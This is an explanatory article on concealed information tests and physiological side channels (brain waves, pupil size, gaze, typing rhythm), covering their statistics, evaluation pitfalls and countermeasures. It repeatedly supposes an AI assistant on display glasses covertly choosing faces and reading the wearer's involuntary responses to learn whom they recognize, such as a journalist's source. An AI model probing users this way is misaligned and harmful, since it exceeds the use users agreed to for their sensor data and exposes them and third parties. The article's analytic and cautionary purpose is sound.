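# Side channels that reveal what a person recognizes, and AI systems that could exploit them

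## What recognition is and which signals show it

A person who sees a familiar face, hears a familiar name or reads a familiar number reacts within about a second. The pupils widen, the skin sweats slightly, the heart slows, and the electrical activity of the brain changes. These reactions are involuntary, and sensors can record them even if the person says nothing. Since the 1950s psychologists have used such recordings to test whether suspects know the details of a crime. Some consumer devices now have suitable sensors, and an AI system on such a device may both choose what the user sees and analyze the sensor data.

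In October 2026, *XREAL AURA* (Izadi, 2026) presented a pair of display glasses that come with Google's AI assistant, Gemini. Suppose that a headset of this general kind also has a small camera that measures where the wearer is looking and how wide their pupils are, and that the assistant shows the wearer ten faces over some period. If the wearer is a journalist and one of the faces belongs to a confidential source, measurements that revealed which people the wearer knows could help identify that source.

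Recognition here means the response to something already stored in memory. This is much narrower than what people usually fear a machine might read. The wearer can recognize a face without lying about it or feeling strongly about it, and while thinking mostly about something else. A perfect detector of recognition would give the assistant a yes or a no for each face, but it would not reveal how the wearer came to know the person or what the wearer thinks of them. However, the assistant chose the pictures, so it may already know whose faces they are, in which case a yes alone would be very informative.

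### The orienting response

Most researchers explain these reactions through the orienting response, an automatic reaction that turns attention toward something new or important. Ivan Pavlov noticed it in dogs he had trained to respond to a signal, which failed to respond when something unexpected happened because they turned to investigate it. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's review of the science behind lie detectors, gives the example of a guest at a noisy party who seems to hear only one conversation but turns when somebody across the room says the guest's name. During this response, the heart slows, the senses sharpen, sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, the pupils widen and the blood vessels in the limbs narrow.

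According to *Habituation of Central and Electrodermal Responses to an Auditory Two-Stimulus Oddball Paradigm*, a new item sets off this reaction because it doesn't match what the brain has just been registering, while a significant item sets it off because it matches a stored memory of something that matters. A recognition test relies on the match with memory, so it has to keep novelty the same for every item. Otherwise a large response might only mean that the person had not seen the item before.

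The response also wears off with repetition. Barry, Steiner-Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of interstimulus interval and significance on electrodermal and central measures*, played people the same tone ten times, then a different tone, then the original again. The skin's response shrank over the ten tones, jumped at the change and was still somewhat raised when the original tone returned. It was also larger when listeners had to count the tones, which made the tones matter to them. This is the full pattern that theory predicts for an orienting response. None of the five P300 components they measured followed the whole pattern. The P300 is a positive brain wave that appears about 300 to 800 milliseconds after a rare and meaningful item. These results suggest that it is related to orienting but doesn't directly measure it.

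A recording from someone who is hiding something may also mix recognition with the effort of hiding it. In *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, Ben-Shakhar (2012) accepts orienting as the main explanation but points out that a suspect's heart may stay slow for 15 seconds after a crime detail comes up, when orienting should slow it for only one to five. Ben-Shakhar suggests that the extra slowing comes from inhibition, the effort of holding back a response.

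### Lykken's test and the polygraph

David Lykken, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, built a test on this reaction in 1959. He called it the guilty knowledge test, and researchers now call it the concealed information test. Suppose a thief has taken earrings from a safe, and only the thief and the investigators know what is missing. The examiner names five things one at a time (a ring, a necklace, the earrings, a watch, a bracelet) and records the suspect's response to each. The earrings are the probe item, which only someone who knows what was stolen would find special. The other four are irrelevant items, chosen so that an uninformed person has no reason to single out any of the five.

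Somebody who knows nothing about the theft will still respond most strongly to one of the five items, and one time in five it will be the earrings, so a single question proves little. Asking several questions protects innocent people better. The National Research Council calculates that with five questions about five different details, an uninformed person has a one in 3,125 chance of responding most strongly to the right item every time. That figure assumes that the items are equally plausible and that the five responses are independent.

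Lykken tried the method on 49 male students, some of whom had acted out a murder, a theft or both. Each student sat blindfolded and listened to six multiple-choice questions about each crime while electrodes on his fingers recorded changes in skin conductance. For example, the choices for where the thief had hidden the loot included the men's room, the coat rack and a locker. A question scored two points if the correct alternative drew the student's largest response and one point if it drew the second largest. Lykken counted anyone with more than six of the twelve possible points as guilty of that crime. Across both crimes, he correctly classified 44 of the 50 guilty cases and all 48 innocent ones. One of the students he correctly identified as guilty was a Hungarian émigré who, years before, had kept up a false identity through interrogation by the Soviet secret police.

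The usual polygraph examination can run on the same machine, but the examiner asks an accusing question ("Did you take that $5000?") and compares the response with that to another uncomfortable question, such as whether the person ever stole from someone who trusted them before the age of 18. In theory, a guilty person will react more to the accusation and an innocent person more to the comparison question. But innocent people can also react to an accusation, as in the National Research Council's example of a weapons scientist who has done nothing wrong and is asked, "Have you committed espionage?" No bodily response is unique to deception, so the examiner cannot tell this scientist's alarm from a spy's. Ben-Shakhar reports that most researchers think the accusing-question method lacks a scientific foundation. American police still prefer it, and only Japan uses the concealed information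 test as its routine method.

### Why a response to an item is not a lie, an emotion or a thought

Lykken's students had orders not to answer any question. They told no lies during the test, and it worked anyway.

More recent brain recordings also show that the brain wave linked to recognition can appear without a lie. In *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 20 people steal a pair of earrings from an office and told them to hide their reactions during the test that followed. Another 20 acted as witnesses, who watched a video of the theft and were told to respond naturally. Both groups then saw the word for the stolen item among the names of four other pieces of jewelry, plus a wallet that served as a cue to press a key. Among the thieves, the brain wave that peaked at about 590 milliseconds averaged 2.1 microvolts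 for the earrings and 0.4 for the other jewelry. Among the witnesses, who had nothing to hide, the figures were 7.6 and 0.2. The difference in size between the groups is hard to interpret, since the thieves had handled the earrings and the witnesses had only seen them on video. A slow negative wave at the front of the head, almost two seconds after the word appeared, was larger for the earrings only in the people trying to conceal.

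Emotion is harder to exclude, so the test compares a person's responses to the correct item with their responses to the others. Lykken gave the students electric shocks during the questioning to make them anxious. Anxiety may raise a person's responses in general, but an innocent person doesn't know which items are correct, so anxiety won't consistently raise their responses to those items more than to the others.

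The response shows that an item stands out for this person but not why, so the examiner has to supply the reason. The National Research Council gives the example of a murder committed with a nickel-plated revolver. An innocent suspect who owns an unregistered pistol of another kind may react to every question about handguns. Ben-Shakhar adds that innocent people may learn details of a crime from the news or during police questioning, and can then respond much like the culprit. In the headset case, a response to a face could come from a friendship, a court case, a television program or a resemblance to a cousin.

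### Brain waves, eyes and typing

Three families of signals matter most for the devices that people might wear or use.

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity as tiny voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp and a neutral point such as the earlobe. Rosenfeld, in *P300 in detecting concealed information*, describes a typical recording in which a person's own birth date made up 17 percent of the dates on a screen and produced a clear P300 wave, while the other dates did not. The wave is so small compared with the brain's ongoing activity that researchers usually have to average recordings from many presentations of the same item to see it, which causes much of the difficulty in brain-wave tests.

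The eyes give two signals of recognition, gaze and pupil size. People tend to scan familiar faces with fewer, more focused fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot, usually for a fraction of a second). Measuring pupil size is called pupillometry. *Pupillometry* (Mathôt, 2018) describes a quick widening of the pupil that peaks between half a second and one second after something captures attention. This widening is small compared with the pupil's response to light, and anything that makes the mind work harder also widens the pupil. A camera can record both gaze and pupil size from a distance.

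*Subtle Gaze and Pupil Dynamics* (Chen, Mathôt and Akyürek, 2026) reports two experiments close to the headset case. Students watched fast streams of moving faces and looked for one whose sex differed from the rest. The faces they were supposed to ignore included their own mother or father and two strangers, each shown exactly as often as the parent. The students' pupils widened more for the parent, although the task had nothing to do with family. Gaze added little. The effect was clear in the group, but the researchers could detect it in only 55.2 percent of participants in one experiment and 33.3 percent in the other. The participants had known their parents' faces all their lives, and a laboratory eye tracker recorded their eyes while a rest held their heads still, so the headset would probably do worse with an acquaintance.

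Typing is the third family of signals. Any program that receives key presses can record how long a person holds each key and how much time passes between keys, without extra hardware. Recognition can affect this timing in at least two ways. First, when people must press a key to sort items quickly, they are slower on the items they secretly recognize. *No evidence for the utility of negative cues* treats this result as the basis of all concealed information tests that use reaction times. The usual explanation is a conflict between the honest answer and the one the person has to give. Second, a name or number that a person has typed hundreds of times tends to come out in a different rhythm from an unfamiliar one, because the fingers have learned it.

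### Passive observation and active probing

A side channel is a signal that reveals information as a by-product of some other activity. For example, a headset may include an eye tracker so the wearer can select a button by looking at it. The same camera also captures the wearer's pupils, which the wearer may not have considered when agreeing to select buttons this way. A person wearing polygraph electrodes, by contrast, knows their only purpose.

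A system can use a side channel through passive observation or active probing. In passive observation, it records whatever happens. If a wearer's pupils widen on the street, the cause might be an old friend, a passing cloud or the memory of an unpaid bill. In active probing, one party both chooses what appears and reads the response. That party knows what the person saw and when, can repeat it, and can compare it with similar items that serve as a baseline. Lykken's test relies on all of these, and they come from control over the display. A better sensor cannot replace them. Averaging brain waves requires knowing when each item appeared, and a change in pupil size is hard to interpret without knowing how bright the scene was.

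An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, could act as the examiner on a headset. It could also choose the next picture based on the person's last response, which Lykken's fixed list of questions did not allow.

### Four facts to establish first

Anyone estimating how much a given system could learn first needs four facts about it, which design documents or the manufacturer can usually provide.

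An assistant that chooses the pictures on the display can probe what the wearer recognizes, but it can only observe if the wearer or an unrelated app chooses every picture. An assistant might also be unable to insert pictures but able to rank the ones a photo app shows. An assessor should treat ranking as partial control, because it lets the assistant decide which pictures appear often and which appear next to each other.

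The assessor has to know which data reaches the assistant, and how many times per second. A camera near the eye doesn't necessarily give software a continuous record of pupil size. Some programs may receive only the point on the screen where the wearer is looking, and others only the fact that the wearer selected something.

The assistant must choose among ten possible answers if it knows that the wearer has met exactly one of the ten people, and among 1,024 if the wearer may know any number of them, from none to all. Unlike Lykken's examiner, the assistant does not know the correct answer. Researchers call a test without a known correct answer a searching concealed information test, because the examiner looks for whichever item draws the strongest response. Lykken considered reading suspects the names of their fellow suspects to see which name stood out, but judged that this could never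 be as certain as a test on known details. The method also works best when few of the items are meaningful, so a wearer who knows eight of the ten people would probably be harder to read than one who knows a single person.

Finally, it matters whether the person knows about the test, because someone who knows can refuse, look away or try to distort the response. Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to Deceive*, found that classifiers could use gaze to distinguish people who knew the details of a mock theft from people who did not, as long as the informed people looked at the pictures naturally. When students who had committed the theft controlled their gaze to hide it, the classifiers could not tell them from students who knew nothing. Knowing about the test may not help people hide other signals. In the laboratory studies that Ben-Shakhar reviews, skin conductance revealed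 recognition more clearly when people had a reason to avoid detection. Some tests also leave people little opportunity to resist. Rosenzweig and Bonneh (2020), in *Concealed information revealed by involuntary eye movements on the fringe of awareness*, found traces of recognition in tiny involuntary eye movements in response to faces that the viewers could barely see.

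## How to measure what a signal reveals

Kim, Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Electroencephalogram-Based Deception Detection in Concealed Information Test under Low Stimulus Heterogeneity*, recorded EEG from 60 people, 30 of whom had just stolen a piece of jewelry in a staged theft. The standard analysis checks whether a person's P300 wave is reliably larger for the stolen item than for the other items. It flagged 15 of the 30 thieves and one of the 30 innocent people.

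A test's hit rate is the share of people with the knowledge that it flags, here 50 percent. Its false alarm rate is the share of people without the knowledge that it flags, here about 3 percent. The overall accuracy was about 73 percent, but that figure doesn't show that nearly all the errors were missed thieves.

Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the examiner counts a person as knowledgeable. Lowering the threshold catches more thieves but also flags more innocent people. A hit rate means little without its false alarm rate, since a test that flags everybody has a hit rate of 100 percent.

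### Effect size and AUC

The effect size d describes how well a signal separates two groups before anyone picks a threshold. It is the gap between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group:

d = (average of knowledgeable people − average of unknowing people) / standard deviation

For example, Lukács and Specker (2020), in *Dispersion matters*, collected 12 versions of the reaction-time test that researchers had tried on both knowledgeable and unknowing people. On average, knowledgeable people took 36.8 milliseconds longer to respond to the probe item than to the irrelevant items (standard deviation 33.6), while unknowing people took 1.9 milliseconds longer (standard deviation 23.5). The two standard deviations combine to about 29 (the square root of the average of their squares), so d is (36.8 − 1.9) / 29, or 1.20.

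If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, d converts directly into AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen knowledgeable person scores above a randomly chosen unknowing one:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its center. The √2 appears because AUC compares two people, and the difference between two people's scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of one person's score. For the reaction-time tests, the formula gives Φ(0.85), or 0.80, and the actual average across the 12 versions was 0.79. For brain waves, *Decoding deception with the P300* (Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, 2025) reports an average d of 1.59, which gives Φ(1.12), or about 0.87.

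An AUC of 0.87 can overstate how useful a signal is, because it averages over all thresholds and most uses need a low false alarm rate. If scores follow a bell curve and d = 1.59, a threshold that flags 20 percent of people without the knowledge catches 77 percent of people with it. The hit rate falls to 62 percent at a 10 percent false alarm rate and to 23 percent at a 1 percent rate.

A larger average response doesn't guarantee a better test. In one of Lukács and Specker's simulations, a method that slowed knowledgeable people by about 47 milliseconds had an AUC of 0.81, while one that slowed them by only 27 milliseconds had an AUC of 0.86, because its scores varied much less.

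### Why base rates matter

The base rate is the share of the people tested who really have the knowledge. Suppose a test has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, which is better than the average P300 test, and an examiner uses it on 10,000 people of whom one in 100 is knowledgeable. The test flags 80 of the 100 knowledgeable people. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 others. Only 80 of the 1,070 positive results are right, or about 7 percent. In general:

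share of positive results that are right = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

In a typical laboratory study, half the participants are knowledgeable, and at that base rate 89 percent of the same test's positive results would be right. In the headset case, if the wearer knows exactly one of the ten faces, the base rate is one in ten and 47 percent would be right. An assistant that acted on one positive result would be wrong about half the time, although the result would greatly shorten its list of candidates.

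Screening for spies is much harder because spies are rare. In *Appendix I* of its polygraph review, the National Research Council considers a population in which at most one person in 1,000 is a major security risk. Even under optimistic assumptions about the polygraph, it expects the test to wrongly flag at least hundreds of people for each spy or terrorist it correctly identifies.

Schneier (2010), in *More Brain Scans to Detect Future Terrorists*, raised the same objection to a P300 test that had identified 10 of 12 volunteers planning a mock attack. A reader replied that the test had flagged none of its 12 innocent participants. But 12 people are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a test that wrongly flags 22 percent of innocent people would still flag none out of 12 about one time in 20.

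### Why several questions help

Asking about several different details reduces false alarms. With five questions of five options each, a person who doesn't know the details has a (1/5)^5, or 1 in 3,125, chance of responding most strongly to the probe item on every question. But a person who does know them won't always respond most strongly to the probe, so the examiner has to decide how many of the five are enough to indicate recognition.

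The table assumes that a knowledgeable person responds most strongly to the probe item 80 percent of the time, and that the answers to different questions are independent.

| Rule for flagging a person | Unknowing people flagged | Knowledgeable people flagged | Positive results that are right if one person in 100 knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, probe item strongest | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| At least 3 of 5 questions | 5.8% | 94% | 14% |
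| At least 4 of 5 questions | 0.7% | 74% | 53% |
| All 5 questions | 0.03% | 33% | 91% |

Requiring a positive response to at least three of five questions produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than relying on a single question. Stricter rules make a positive result more trustworthy but miss more people who have the knowledge.

These gains depend on the errors being independent. The innocent pistol owner will probably react to handguns again if the examiner repeats the question, so five repetitions could produce the same false alarm five times. A system that shows the wearer five photographs of the same person has the same problem if that person looks like the wearer's cousin.

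Extra questions may also leave less time to repeat each item, and brain-wave tests need those repetitions to average out noise. This could explain why Knappe and colleagues found no reliable benefit from extra questions in P300 tests after accounting for other differences between the studies.

### Measuring a leak in bits

Hit rates suit yes-or-no questions. When a secret has many possible values, such as a birth month or a PIN, it is more useful to ask how much uncertainty remains after the measurement. Entropy, written H, measures this uncertainty in bits:

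H = −Σ p log2(p)

The sum runs over all the possible answers, and p is the probability of each one given everything the observer knows. If K answers are equally likely, H equals log2(K). For the 12 birth months this is 3.58 bits. If the observer is certain of the answer, H is zero. The relative entropy reduction expresses how far a measurement has moved the observer from complete ignorance toward certainty:

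relative entropy reduction = 1 − H/log2(K)

A 2012 study of consumer EEG headsets reported a 43 percent reduction in uncertainty. A reduction of that size would lower the uncertainty about a person's birth month from 3.58 bits to about 2.04 bits, roughly the same as a choice among four equally likely months.

A larger percentage reduction in entropy does not always mean a higher success rate. Suppose one detector names the right month half the time, and when it is wrong the other 11 months are equally likely. The remaining entropy is 2.73 bits, a reduction of 24 percent. Another detector always narrows the 12 months to four but cannot choose between them. It reduces entropy by 44 percent, but a guess based on it would be right only a quarter of the time, so an attacker with a single guess would prefer the first detector.

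The average can also hide large differences between people. A 43 percent reduction could mean that the system narrows everyone's birth month to about four candidates, or that it learns the exact month for 43 people in 100 and nothing about the other 57. Someone choosing safeguards should ask for the results for each person as well as the average.

The formula also assumes that all K answers were equally likely before the measurement. That is roughly true of birth months but not of PINs. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, or 13.3 bits, but many people pick a year or a simple pattern, so an attacker starts with less than 13.3 bits of uncertainty. In such cases the assessor should replace log2(K) with the entropy before the measurement. Otherwise the calculation will include information the attacker already had.

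### What to check in a reported accuracy

All of these calculations assume that the reported rates are accurate, but several common ways of running a study can make those rates wrong.

Many studies test only people who recognize the item and simulate the people who don't. Of the 54 P300 experiments that Knappe and colleagues analyzed, 23 had no unknowing participants. The usual simulation draws random numbers to stand for a person's responses to each item. Lukács and Specker compared this method with real people in reaction-time tests and found that the simulated scores varied about twice as much as the real ones (a standard deviation of 0.89 against 0.43). This made the tests look less accurate than they were. Using the averages across the 12 versions, it would lower the AUC from about 0.79 to about 0.71. Estimating the spread from the knowledgeable group instead gave an average AUC of 0.799,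 against 0.790 with real people.

Simulating unknowing participants doesn't always make a test look better than it is. In the P300 experiments, the average effect was nearly the same with real unknowing participants (1.61) as with simulated ones (1.56). The larger worry is that simulated people have no memories, so a simulation can't reveal a badly chosen probe item, such as one that real people react to because it resembles something they own.

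**Did the researchers choose the threshold on the same data they report?** If so, the threshold is fitted partly to chance features of that group, which can make the test look more accurate than it is. When Lukács and Specker picked the best threshold for each reaction-time data set separately, the average hit rate was 71 percent. When they instead used a threshold chosen on the other data sets, the hit rate fell to 63 percent, while the false alarm rate stayed at 20 percent.

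**Did the detector train and test on the same people, or in the same session?** Recordings from one person on one day share many features unrelated to what the detector is meant to detect, such as how the electrodes sit. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) trained a decoder to tell which of five phrases a person was silently imagining. This task differs from recognition but has the same statistical problem. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The decoder was right 32.7 percent of the time when all of a person's trials were mixed and split at random, 31.5 percent on a separate block of trials from the same person, and 20.6 percent on people it had never seen, which is no better than guessing.

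An evaluation should match the data the real system will have, so testing on the same people is sometimes appropriate. A headset that its owner wears every day might have plenty of chances for calibration, in which case the relevant figure is 31.5 percent. For a device used on a stranger, it is 20.6 percent.

**Could the detector have learned when each recording was made?** *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a data set in which people wrote all the examples of one letter in the same part of the session. The decoder mostly confused neighbors in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not only letters that people write in similar ways. Brain recordings drift over time, so the decoder may have learned when each letter was recorded.

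Repeated pictures cause a similar problem. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined 19 papers that used recordings of ten people looking at 72 images, each shown 72 times. In at least 18, the decoder was trained and tested on responses to the same images. They estimate that this overstated accuracy by 4.46 to 7.42 percent. They also sorted the images into meaningless categories, and the decoders could still identify those categories for images they had been trained on. A recognition detector needs to be tested on faces that were not in its training data, because otherwise it may have learned only how the brain responds to particular photographs.

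**Does the probe item differ from the others in anything besides familiarity?** If the photograph of the known person is brighter than the rest, the pupils will respond to the light. If the probe word is the only short one, people may read it faster. The simplest check is to show the same items to people who would not recognize the probe. In Kim and colleagues' staged-theft experiment, innocent participants had an average P300 of 6.11 microvolts for both the probe and the irrelevant items, so the probe did not stand out to people who had no reason to recognize it.

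In most laboratory tests, participants have never come across the irrelevant items, so the probe item is the only familiar one. Kim and colleagues also removed this advantage by having everyone handle all five kinds of jewelry beforehand. The thieves' brain waves were still larger for the stolen item on average, at 8.15 microvolts against 5.79, but the standard method detected only half of the thieves, with one false alarm. A neural network trained on other participants detected 77 percent, also with one false alarm. A clear difference between group averages therefore does not guarantee good detection of individuals. The headset case may be closer to this experiment than to the usual one, because a wearer may know several of the faces slightly.

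**Who were the participants, and what did they have to lose?** Knappe and colleagues analyzed P300 experiments that all took place in laboratories, mostly with healthy young adults. Depression and substance use can change the P300, so the results may not apply to everyone. The participants in Kim's study thought they would lose about 30 dollars if the test found them guilty. The National Research Council notes that the stakes in mock crimes almost never match those of real investigations. It found no clear evidence for polygraph examiners' argument that laboratory studies therefore underestimate how well the polygraph works on motivated people.

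For consumer devices, the move away from the laboratory may matter more than the stakes. In the reaction-time data, effects were about half a standard deviation smaller in online studies than in laboratory studies, but there were too few studies to be sure of the difference.

### Decoding the condition and decoding the state

An evaluation can pass all these checks and still measure something other than what its title states. *Crouching Task, Hidden State* (Touati and Fekete, 2026) showed this with a stress detector. Participants took a standard stress test in which they rested, waited for instructions, practiced, and then did mental arithmetic at three levels of difficulty while a cash reward on the screen shrank with every mistake. Sensors recorded EEG, heart activity, skin conductance, eye movements and pupil size, and a webcam recorded face and posture. Touati and Fekete trained a model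 to tell which of seven conditions a person was in, and tested it on people who were not in the training data.

On the 158 test recordings in the comparison, the model was right 85.21 percent of the time, compared with 65.04 percent for a model without eye tracking. A model that used only eye tracking did almost as well as one that used every sensor, at 90.28 percent against 90.78 percent on the 147 recordings that allowed this comparison.

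These results would suggest that the eyes reveal stress better than the brain or the heart does only if the conditions were a good measure of stress. Touati and Fekete tested this by comparing the model's output with how people performed. Across the whole session, the output of the model with eye tracking followed reaction times fairly well (a correlation of −0.53, against −0.08 without eye tracking). But the tasks sped up from one condition to the next, and within a single condition, neither model's output tracked reaction times, correct answers or missed trials. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned to recognize the task, because each condition had its own screen layout and response routine, which made the eyes move differently.

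They then applied the same model, without retraining, to 177 sessions of a different task, in which people followed moving discs on a screen. Its score separated rest from tracking with an AUC of 0.96, but easy from hard tracking with an AUC of only 0.64. Among repetitions at the same difficulty, the score had no relation to how hard people said the task felt.

This evidence has limits. Touati and Fekete separately tuned the model that lacked eye tracking, so the 20-point gap is not only the effect of removing one sensor. Every participant went through the conditions in the same order, so the effect of a condition can't be separated from the effect of time or fatigue. The participants were also 99 percent male. These limits don't weaken the main point that high accuracy on the experimenter's labels can reveal nothing about how a person feels.

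The same gap can exist in research on recognition, because "probe" and "irrelevant" are also labels for what the experimenter showed. A detector might tell the two apart by picking up the brightness of a picture, its place on the screen or the key the person had to press. One way to check is to ask participants afterward which items they remember. If the detector responds to recognition, its scores should be higher for probe items a person remembers than for those they have forgotten, even though both carry the same label.

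## Judging brain-wave tests for concealed knowledge

On average, P300 tests separate knowledgeable from unknowing people better than skin conductance, breathing or heart rate do. They work best when the person pays attention, doesn't resist, and is tested on information they know extremely well, such as their own name. Otherwise they can fail badly. In published experiments, the tests caught anywhere from 11 to 100 percent of knowledgeable people.

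### Why the item must be both rare and meaningful

Psychologists usually produce the P300 brain wave with an oddball task, a series of two kinds of events in which one is much rarer than the other. In *P300 in detecting concealed information and deception*, Rosenfeld (2019) writes that the wave depends on two conditions, rarity and meaning. A 1984 experiment isolated the effect of meaning. People studied a list of words and later saw 60 of them mixed with 60 new ones. Their P300 was larger for the old words they correctly recognized than for the new ones, although both kinds were equally common.

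Instructions alone can make an item meaningful. In Kim and colleagues' staged theft, everyone had to press a different key for the word "banknote," which came up about one time in six. The innocent participants' P300 averaged 12.3 microvolts for the banknote and 6.1 for the jewelry. Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012) point out in *A comment on Farwell (2012)* that any event that violates a person's expectations can produce a P300. A large P300 therefore doesn't prove that the person remembers something.

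In a concealed information test, each item appears about equally often. If a thief took earrings, the word "earrings" comes up about as often as "necklace" or "watch." That word is rare only for the thief, who sorts the list into the item they took and everything else. An uninformed person sees several pieces of jewelry, none of them special. For a headset wearer who knows most of the ten faces, familiar faces would be the common category.

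### Two ways to run the test

The original procedure, the three-stimulus protocol, dates from the late 1980s. In the first version from Rosenfeld's laboratory at Northwestern University, each student pretended to steal one of ten items, such as a watch or a portable radio, from a lunch box. The names of various items then appeared on a screen, one about every three seconds. The student pressed a "no" button for every item, including the stolen one, except the target. The target was an item that had not been in the box, and the experimenters had chosen it beforehand to require a different response.

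People have to read every word because they can't predict when the target will appear. If someone misses too many targets, the examiner discards the recording. In a typical test, the probe and the target each make up about 15 percent of the presentations, and irrelevant items make up the other 70 percent. In one experiment, the stolen item produced a P300 in nine of the ten students. The experiment had no innocent students, so it couldn't measure a false alarm rate.

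In 2008 the same laboratory introduced the complex trial protocol, which splits each trial into two parts:

1. An item, such as a date, appears for 300 milliseconds. It is either the probe or an irrelevant item, and the person presses the same button in both cases to show that they saw it.
2. Between 1.3 and 1.8 seconds later, a string of digits appears. The person presses one button for 11111 and another for any other string, such as 22222.

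The examiner also interrupts at random to ask which item just appeared, and warns people beforehand that more than one wrong answer will have consequences.

The complex trial protocol separates recognition from the target decision because a second task shrinks the P300. In the three-stimulus protocol, a thief who sees "earrings" must decide whether it is the target while also recognizing it. In the complex trial protocol, that decision comes later, so the response to the probe should be larger.

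Both protocols are demanding for the person being tested. A test with the complex trial protocol can take 20 to 25 minutes of steady watching and button pressing.

### From brain waves to a verdict on one person

Examiners usually measure the P300 at an electrode toward the back of the head, where it is largest. They average all the recordings for a type of item and then apply the peak-to-peak method. A program finds the 100-millisecond stretch of the averaged wave with the highest average voltage between 300 and 800 milliseconds after the item appeared, then the stretch of the same length with the lowest average voltage between 800 and 1,300 milliseconds. The size of the P300 is the difference between these two averages.

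The dip after the P300 peak comes largely from a filter that removes slow drifts from the signal, but it is still useful. Its depth is related to how steeply the P300 falls (a correlation of 0.67), which the peak's height doesn't show. Rosenfeld reports that the peak-to-peak method, which measures from the peak to the dip, is 25 to 35 percent more accurate than measuring the peak's height alone. Other laboratories have confirmed the advantage.

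The examiner then has to decide whether the probe's wave is larger than the others by more than chance would explain. One person provides only one average for the probe and one for the irrelevant items. The usual solution is a bootstrap, which estimates the effect of chance by resampling the person's own recordings. Suppose there are 30 usable recordings for the probe and 120 for the irrelevant items:

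1. The program draws 30 recordings at random from the probe's 30, putting each one back before the next draw. Some recordings come up twice and others not at all. It averages the 30 and measures the P300.
2. It does the same with 120 draws from the irrelevant recordings.
3. It subtracts the second figure from the first and repeats the whole process at least 100 times.
4. If the probe's wave was larger in at least 90 percent of the rounds, the test flags the person as knowledgeable.

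For people who don't know the probe, the figure should average about 50 percent, but it varies from person to person. About one in ten of them will reach 90 percent by chance, so the rule has a false alarm rate of roughly 10 percent. Everyone below 90 percent counts as unknowing, whether they score 85 percent or 40 percent, so a negative result is weak evidence that the person doesn't know.

The bootstrap needs no calibration, so an examiner can use it on a stranger. The examiner normally has to know which item is the probe, but one who doesn't can treat the item with the largest P300 as the probe and compare it with the second largest. The mock-attack test described earlier caught ten of its 12 planners this way, and all 12 when the examiners knew the correct details. Comparing the largest P300 with the average of all the others produced too many false alarms, as one would expect, since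 some item always comes out largest.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Memory detection with the Concealed Information Test* (Meijer, Klein Selle and colleagues, 2014) pooled laboratory studies of four signals. The average effect size d was 1.89 for the P300, 1.55 for skin conductance, 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. The P300 had a larger effect than skin conductance in tests on personal details, such as the participant's name or birth date, but not in mock crimes.

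Knappe and colleagues updated the P300 part of this work with 16 more studies and found an average effect of 1.59. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar experiment would probably fall, runs from 0.31 to 2.87. This corresponds to AUCs from 0.59, a little better than guessing, to 0.98, nearly perfect, so the average is a poor guide to any particular test.

The analysis started with 90 studies or experimental conditions and kept 54. To be included, an experiment had to use a mock crime or personal details, measure the P300 peak to peak, report how well the test worked, and show the probe in no more than a third of the presentations. Experiments were excluded if people only imagined, watched or planned a crime, or if they involved practice sessions, feedback on performance, or innocent participants who had learned about the crime. These rules make the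 experiments more comparable, but they also remove complications that are common in real investigations. The rules also exclude studies with perfect hit rates, which is puzzling because eight of the 54 entries list a hit rate of 100 percent.

Rosenfeld is an author of 36 of the 54 entries. The simple average d is 1.89 for those 36 and 1.25 for the other 18. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers tested. The two averages are close for personal details, at 2.07 and 1.93, but further apart for mock crimes without countermeasures, at 1.62 and 1.07. Four of the eight entries behind the 1.07 average come from a single study that deliberately varied how well people had learned the item. Other laboratories have reproduced the strong results for personal details but have had less success with details of a crime.

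The entries are also not all independent. For example, three come from one experiment by Lukács, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *The first independent study on the Complex Trial Protocol*, and share one control group of 14 people. Knappe and colleagues did not formally assess publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes more often than failures. If there is such a bias, the true average is lower than 1.59.

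The analysis produced two different results on countermeasures. The average d was 1.35 in experiments with countermeasures and 1.67 in those without, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.29). In a regression that also included item type and protocol, countermeasures reduced d by 1.05 (p < 0.01).

Differences in protocol explain most of this conflict. In the regression, the complex trial protocol adds 1.11 back to d when people use countermeasures, which cancels the loss. Ten of the 15 entries with countermeasures used that protocol, so the simple comparison mostly reflected tests that resist countermeasures. For a mock crime, the regression implies that countermeasures cut d from 1.30 to 0.25 in the three-stimulus protocol but barely change it in the complex trial protocol (1.24 without them and 1.30 with them).

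The regression is the better guide, but only five entries, from three studies, combine countermeasures with the older protocol. The data table also lists one 2004 experiment as using the complex trial protocol, which didn't exist until 2008.

### How people beat the test, and two replies

A person can beat a P300 test by enlarging their responses to the irrelevant items so that the probe no longer stands out. Their response to the probe does not have to shrink.

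Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues (2004), in *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information*, tested whether 33 students could beat such a test. Eleven committed a mock crime, 11 committed it and learned a countermeasure, and 11 were innocent. The countermeasure was a small hidden act, such as pressing a finger against the leg or wiggling a toe, whenever an irrelevant item of a certain category appeared. Having to respond to the irrelevant item gives it a meaning. The test caught nine of the 11 untrained culprits (82 percent) but only two of the 11 trained ones (18 percent). It also flagged one innocent student.

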